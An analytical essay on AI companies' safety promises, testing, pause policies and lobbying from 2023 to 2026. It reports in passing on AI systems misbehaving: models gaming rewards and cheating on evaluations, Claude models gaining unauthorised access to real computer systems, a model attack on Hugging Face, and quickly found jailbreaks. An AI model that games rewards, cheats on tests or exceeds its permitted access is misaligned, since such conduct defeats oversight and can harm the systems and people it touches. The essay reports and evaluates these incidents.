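Musk presented xAI's Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and said it topped the benchmarks. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) described "an accelerating race" between xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Although Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, xAI published no system card with the model. The company had not joined the White House commitments but had signed the Seoul commitments.

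Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI did not respond when asked whether Grok 4 had a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless", and Futurism quotes similar criticism from a researcher at OpenAI. Both researchers work for competitors, but those companies publish system cards, so they were asking xAI to do no more than its rivals did.

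Users soon found that when they asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", from a meme about an earlier version of Grok. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI said it immediately investigated and fixed both problems. Neither was a catastrophic danger, but the questions that exposed them were so ordinary that even modest testing should have included them.

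xAI published a draft safety framework in time for the summit in France. It completed the framework, and released its first model card, only around the end of August, about half a year after the Seoul deadline. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes its rule on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Under the rule, xAI may deploy a model that is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. AI Lab Watch objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the test's cases would pass, so the threshold seems unlikely to delay many launches.

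### Were the shorter tests worse?

OpenAI's point about automation depends on whether automated tests can detect the flaws that matter. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that testers have a 5 per cent chance of finding on any given day. Their chance of finding it is about 23 per cent in five days (1 − 0.95⁵) and 99.8 per cent in roughly six months (120 working days). If automation lets them do ten days' work in one, they can do fifty days' work in five, and the chance is 92 per cent. That might be an acceptable trade. But if the automated tests can't detect this kind of flaw, the chance after five days is still 23 per cent.

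GPT-4o may have had a flaw of that kind. The Raines' complaint cites figures from the system card OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one prompt at a time, but 73.5 per cent when the test used conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before its release. If they are right, another six months of the same tests would have found nothing. (With more time, of course, somebody might have thought of testing longer conversations.)

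Problems that users find after a launch are weak evidence that testing was too short, because hundreds of millions of people will find flaws that any team would miss. A better check would be to give a second team several months with a model that the first team tested in days, then count the serious flaws that only the second team found. Internal records would also help, especially if they show when testers received the final model, which planned tests they dropped and which known problems remained at launch.

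Some of those records may come out in court. The National Law Review expects plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases to seek internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records. In July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge that the number of such lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

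### Government testing in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the US government had begun to influence launch dates. It first had Anthropic restrict access to two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities, and later let the company release them again. It then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which OpenAI gave to only about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reports that the Department of Commerce approved a public launch after the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran further safety tests. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

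According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the model's hacking abilities "within hours", and OpenAI says it fixed them before the public release. So a short test can be very useful if the testers are good and the company has time to act on what they find. OpenAI still sells GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, although METR reported that it cheated more than any other public model METR had assessed.

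OpenAI said it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening its safeguards, longer than the days that testers described in 2025. But it criticized the government's hold, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the company called the limited preview a "short-term step". The delay is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI would have waited by choice. It does suggest that a government can slow competing companies without requiring any of them to slow down first, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the two closest rivals, both had to wait. However, the government intervened case by case, over hacking, and a company can't count on the next rival facing the same hold.

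OpenAI came closer to a voluntary delay when it paused some frontier training in August 2026, but the pause followed an accident and did not hold back a finished model that had failed its tests.

SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, launched Grok 4.5 in the same week as GPT-5.6's public release. The company again published no safety report with the model, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. This time the group argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law, because California now requires large AI developers to publish transparency reports when they release new frontier models.

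## Promises to pause, and how they were rewritten

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published a more detailed promise to stop if its models became too dangerous. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's.

To make a pause promise work, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need. If a model has the ability and the safeguards aren't ready, the company pauses. Such a promise is easy to make because the company doesn't have to stop anything until a model reaches the threshold. After that, keeping the promise may mean losing months of work while rivals carry on.

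### Anthropic's promise of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its models at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have security against theft by criminals in place before training such a model, and to release the model only after experts had tried hard and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

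Because testing takes time, a model could pass a threshold between two tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more processing, and at least every three months. It also designed the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests would give a warning at 100. At worst, Anthropic would test at 99, find nothing and test again at 396, still well short of 600.

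If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too sensitive, Anthropic could resume training after writing a better one. Otherwise, it had to define the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place before resuming. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

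Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". In the main text, it allowed itself one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic advertised its promise to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that the commitment was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by one of its researchers, recommended such policies to campaigners for an AI pause as the concrete proposal their movement lacked.

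### Early exceptions

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, this time in a footnote, and the new wording remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under this wording, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small". It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and work hard to persuade the US government to act. The main text still said that Anthropic would pause training if it lacked the required security. Many readers went on treating this promise as absolute, though the footnote had made it conditional.

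Anthropic changed other parts of its safety policy as its models improved. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic said that few employees could carry out such a theft and that its main worry about weapons involved large numbers of ordinary users. That may well be right, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic had to meet the standard that same month, when it first applied ASL-3 safeguards.

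### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and replaced most of the original structure.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop | Whenever safeguards fall behind the models | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker |
| Careless rivals | No excuse, short of an extreme emergency | A reason not to commit alone to the strictest safeguards |
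| Safeguards for later models | Anthropic defines ASL-4 before it trains ASL-3 models | Developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| Paying for a pause | Anthropic plans its finances to allow one | No such promise |
| Safety goals | Requirements for further training and release | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Test results after release, where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

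Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. The stricter safeguards for more capable models, such as security against theft by most governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but now begins with weaker ones that it tightens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

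The two conditions for stopping leave out the obvious case in which Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, so it has not promised to delay anything. The standard of proof is also high, because Anthropic wants strong evidence about every close competitor. If it were 90 per cent sure that each of four rivals was careful, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 66 per cent sure that all four were. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

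If Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk from the industry's models, and justifies this partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't restore the promise.

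The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, the old policy required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Crossing the old threshold might not have forced a pause, since Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards and had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

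### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic wrote in the new policy that "a collective action problem" drove the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be clear evidence of danger and would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The US government had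 meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Later models might also need security that no company could provide alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the rewrite was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the necessary security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. He also thought the old policy was distorting the company's risk assessments. As Williams and Freund explain, a company has a reason not to admit that a model is dangerous if doing so triggers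 a very burdensome response.

Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since he works for Anthropic and disclosed in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, that he is married to its president. He says he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the company's official explanation. But he also thinks it is bad for responsible companies to slow down when others won't, so both explanations depend on what competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz found the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong.

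The link to competition is clearer here than with OpenAI's compute, because Anthropic states it. A company might prefer to blame its rivals rather than admit that it promised too much. Both explanations could be true, since a promise that looked realistic in 2023 could become too hard to keep because the race had sped up.

### Conditions at the other companies

OpenAI had added a provision about competitors to its own rules ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model with High capabilities until it has safeguards against severe harm. At the Critical level, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

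In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

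These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes acknowledge, but the last one sets a low minimum. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival releasing a dangerous model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then dropped to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

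OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes a very different promise about rivals. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The two promises are compatible, because this one concerns a careful rival and the other a careless one. But OpenAI decides which kind of rival it faces and how close that rival is, so it can keep competing indefinitely without clearly breaking the Charter.

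Google DeepMind attached a similar condition to its framework in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds. Some cited conditions about competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course. The published summary doesn't explain what Meta changed, so the evidence is weakest for Meta.

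Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to explain why the benefits justify the risks, but the policy does allow it to go ahead when the overall danger is high.

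### The pauses of 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the most important counterevidence appeared. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI may be the first leading company to commit to slowing the release of one of its own models because of hacking risks. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered the delay.

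OpenAI confirmed the slowdown on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The reasons it gave were its own models' attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

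It is less certain whether this counts as keeping the pause promise. OpenAI did not say it was invoking the halt clause. It continued some work on Astra under its strictest security controls and held much of the rest until that work could meet them. A halt that ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards could look like this. OpenAI also said its new approach went beyond the current framework, which suggests its managers were responding to the accident as much as to the rules.

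Anthropic also paused, although it had earlier seen no need to follow OpenAI. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it reported that it had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had also slowed down before these incidents. In February, the month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. Anthropic did not say that its policy required any of these steps.

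So a company will sometimes stop without a binding promise, even in a close race. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) observed that the two companies, both reportedly preparing to go public, seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers to each other. But the summer's pauses were short and partial, and they followed public accidents. They also came at about the same time, so neither company found out what happens when one stops for long while its main rival continues. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

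### Is a promise with an exception worth having?

Critics argue that a promise that lapses under competition fails when it is needed most. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments and ask why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying explicitly that people should hold the company to the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he had been right to call the policy empty, in a comment quoted in a discussion of Mowshowitz's article. A reader there asked where he had said so beforehand.

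It is probably too strong to say that Anthropic broke its promise. The company has admitted small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late, but there is no public evidence that it trained or released a model in violation of the main pause rule. The policy also always allowed the board to change it. But Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

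The critics are right that a promise to pause matters mainly when a company has a lot to lose by waiting, because a company with no close rivals loses little. Stricter wording might still not have worked, since Anthropic's board could rewrite an absolute promise as easily as a conditional one. But the old policy did have some effect when the sacrifice it required was moderate. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic build much better defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have, because the work needed cooperation from busy teams across the company.

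The companies' main reply is that if one of them stops alone, less careful developers will take the lead. Whether stopping alone makes the world less safe depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a careful company's next model would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Pausing would avoid that increase, but the company may also lose the chance to reduce the risk through its research and its influence on policy. Continuing is better only if that work would reduce the risk by more than 2 points. Anthropic offers no such estimate, and a company that profits from continuing is likely to rate its own influence highly. Any developer that considers itself more careful than some other can make the same argument, and that probably includes most of them.

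Karnofsky's case against stopping is strongest for the years of delay he thought the old policy might require, and much weaker for a delay of a few weeks, which OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted in 2026.

The other defence is that an honest conditional promise is better than a false absolute one. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to value the new reports and roadmap.

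They are right that a company shouldn't promise what it won't do. But the policy Anthropic replaced was already conditional. Anthropic could have been just as honest by moving the exception out of the footnote, keeping the strict safeguards as the default, and requiring itself to justify publicly any decision to relax them. Under the new policy, it may still argue that its contribution to the risk is small, but it now needs approval from its board and trust to go ahead on that basis.

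Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. They also argue that if only collective action can make a pause safe, as Anthropic reasons, the company should push harder for laws that bind every developer. They write that its efforts so far "seem to lag behind what its own logic suggests".

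## Calls for regulation and lobbying against it

Several AI companies have publicly called for laws that would bind all of them. Their private requests are harder to find, but lobbying produces documents, and US campaign groups must disclose most of their donors.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and have the power to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". A month later *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission about OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act.

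The Act sets strict transparency, traceability and human oversight requirements for AI systems it classes as "high risk". In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked them to scrap an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and to exempt minor uses in schools and hiring, such as drafting exam questions. It also wanted to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment, a request that is easy to defend on safety grounds.

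OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave the developers of powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI influenced the outcome.

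OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views, that the Act had changed a lot since then and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

The contradiction is less stark than it sounds, because OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before the Senate hearing, about a much weaker model than the ones Altman wanted to license. A person could consistently think that GPT-3 needed few rules and that its successors would need a licence. Altman's comments in London in May 2023 are harder to reconcile with his testimony that month. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

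### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them. Many of the companies it covered had just made similar promises in Seoul, but most of them opposed it. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to the bill's author that August that the federal government should set such rules instead. Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

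Amodei described Anthropic's part in a long post on X in December 2026. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) reproduces the full post in Chinese translation. He wrote that all the big companies hated the bill, and that it would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one of them stayed neutral. He spent weeks studying it and asking the companies about their objections, sketched several alternative versions, and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. That letter asked legislators to give up most of the state's power to act before a catastrophe and to rely on liability afterwards. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict. Anthropic then published a cautious letter of support, and Amodei phoned the governor.

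By Amodei's own account, written two years later in answer to a critic, Anthropic lobbied in private for roughly what it supported in public. Some safety advocates attacked Anthropic at the time, and he thinks many of them misjudged the bill's chances. Newsom's veto of even the softened bill fits Amodei's view, though firmer support from Anthropic might have made a veto more awkward.

The industry's opposition counts against the idea that companies neglect safety only because of competition. In the earlier example of two companies, a law that bound both would leave each 14 better off. They would still oppose it if complying cost each more than 14, if they expected it not to bind foreign rivals, or if they didn't think they were neglecting anything important. Any of these could have been true of SB 1047.

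SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already took part in certain federal or European arrangements. Amodei says Anthropic had drafted something stronger, and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large company neutral. Anthropic later promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei credits the company with a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

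### Money in the 2026 elections

By then the argument over regulation had moved into election campaigns. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors.

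The Brockmans gave their own money, which doesn't establish what OpenAI wants. But Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Lehane helped to found the group, which ties it much more closely to the company. Many of OpenAI's staff opposed the group. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a staff revolt, according to Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*, and at least one OpenAI researcher gave money to the campaign for safety rules.

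The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution in February to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own to Public First. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) points out that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and have more left over for campaigns.

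Reports differ on how much Leading the Future has raised. In April the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), while Michigan Public put the figure at more than $75 million in June. The group's own number may include pledges. Hashim and Irwin found that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October. Curi counted $48 million from safety groups and individual donors, so the industry's money is not simply overwhelming the other side's. The spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to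 Sledge's request for comment.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation". In November, the Republican Darline Graham lost in South Carolina despite $4.8 million in supportive spending by Leading the Future's affiliates, the most they spent on a competitive general election race. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending on races for 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Most Republicans backed by either camp lost, and Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

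Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future told Curi that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. The group did spend $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, though Hashim and Irwin treat this as a sign that it had lost its way.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

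In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (The American Bazaar, 2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Many safety advocates saw the bill as a poor exchange for the state rules.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court that the suspension was justified.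 Independent evaluators would check the companies and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. In Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the main complaints are these:

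- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
- The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.
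- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

The complaint about the court is a little overstated, because the government's whole reason for going to court is the danger of leaving the model alone. The lack of any power to set standards seems the more serious flaw, since the field changes every few months. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

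The draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, two of which Anthropic had helped to pass. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. Critics also objected to preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones, in other bills. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act is the best federal framework proposed by July 2026, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

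Anthropic's explanation of its draft bill has shifted. When the draft leaked, a spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. He said the text translated the framework for a few offices that wanted to see it in bill form, and left out ideas that were still too new (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it.

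In December Amodei wrote that the text wasn't meant even as a first draft. He took responsibility for presenting it as complete and for making the preemption too broad, and admitted that he had never read it. But he defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency that can block models at will often has no disciplined process and may end up approving more, while one that must justify itself to a judge becomes more rigorous. That is a reasonable argument for some kind of review, but it doesn't explain why the judge should give no weight to the agency's expertise.

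Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's wish to protect itself after the Trump administration targeted it. The previous summer's restrictions on its models make this plausible. But in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had also tried to limit what officials could do before a disaster, so its distrust of that power began before its trouble with this administration.

### Whose interests do the rules serve?

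Amodei's post drew nearly 1.9 million views and a lot of anger. Some users said his real aim was to hold back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they threaten Anthropic's business, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big US companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their commercial lead.

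A company might ask for safety rules because it is worried about the risks, because it would rather obey one national law than many state ones, because the rules would hurt its rivals more, or because it wants taxpayers to cover the cost of safety (as simulated companies did in a role-play game). These motives can coexist, but they should lead companies to react differently when legislators amend a bill.

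| Main motive | Let states go further than federal law? | Lighter rules for small and open-weight developers? | Pay for its own outside testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about the danger | Yes | Yes, if their models are less dangerous | Yes |
| One national rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| A burden on rivals | Yes, if it hurts rivals more | No | Yes |
| Costs moved to the state | Either | Either | No |

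In its approach to state laws, Anthropic's draft is consistent with wanting one national rule. Amodei now says federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and the next version of the draft could show whether Anthropic's proposal reflects that. Hashim and Irwin say Leading the Future backed preempting state laws without an equivalent federal standard. That goes further than uniformity requires, because a company that only wanted one set of rules would accept a strict one. Fortune (2026) judged in June that a slow Congress suited Leading the Future and a patchwork of state laws suited Anthropic, so Anthropic seems to have offered in its draft to give up a patchwork that benefited it.

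The charge about small rivals is weak for the laws that have passed, since SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is stronger for open-weight models. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the same rule can be much harder for an open-weight developer to follow. That difficulty is also a safety problem, so a rule's effect on rivals doesn't show why a company supports it. Anthropic's timing is some evidence in its favor, because Amodei was working on SB 1047 before Chinese open-weight models were a serious commercial threat, though Meta was already giving its models away.

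There is less evidence that companies are trying to make taxpayers pay for safety testing. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. A federal discussion draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. Public funding would save the companies some money, but it would also pay for testers who have no reason to please them. Funding the center through a levy on the companies would keep the testers independent without subsidizing the companies, and the companies' response to such a levy would be informative.

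Better evidence would come from successive drafts and dated letters showing which clauses each company tried to remove, especially clauses that would burden it more than its rivals. TIME got some of this for OpenAI through a freedom of information request, and Politico got a single draft from Anthropic through a leak. Bullock, whose criticism prompted Amodei's post, says Anthropic's leaders have always talked sensibly about AI legislation and that it is time to judge them by what they do. Amodei has promised to support mandatory audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a power to block unsafe releases. Congress will probably give him the chance to do so in 2027, when Anthropic will have to choose between backing a bill stricter than its own and trying to soften it.

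## What outside measurements show

Outsiders can't see most of a company's safety work, so judging the company by its actions requires outside measurement. Researchers have counted the promises that companies can show they kept, and experts have graded the companies' safety practices. Both methods rely heavily on what the companies publish. Estimates of safety spending would reveal more about the gap, but there are far fewer of them.

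### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have red teams attack their models, to share information about dangers with each other and with governments, and to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft.

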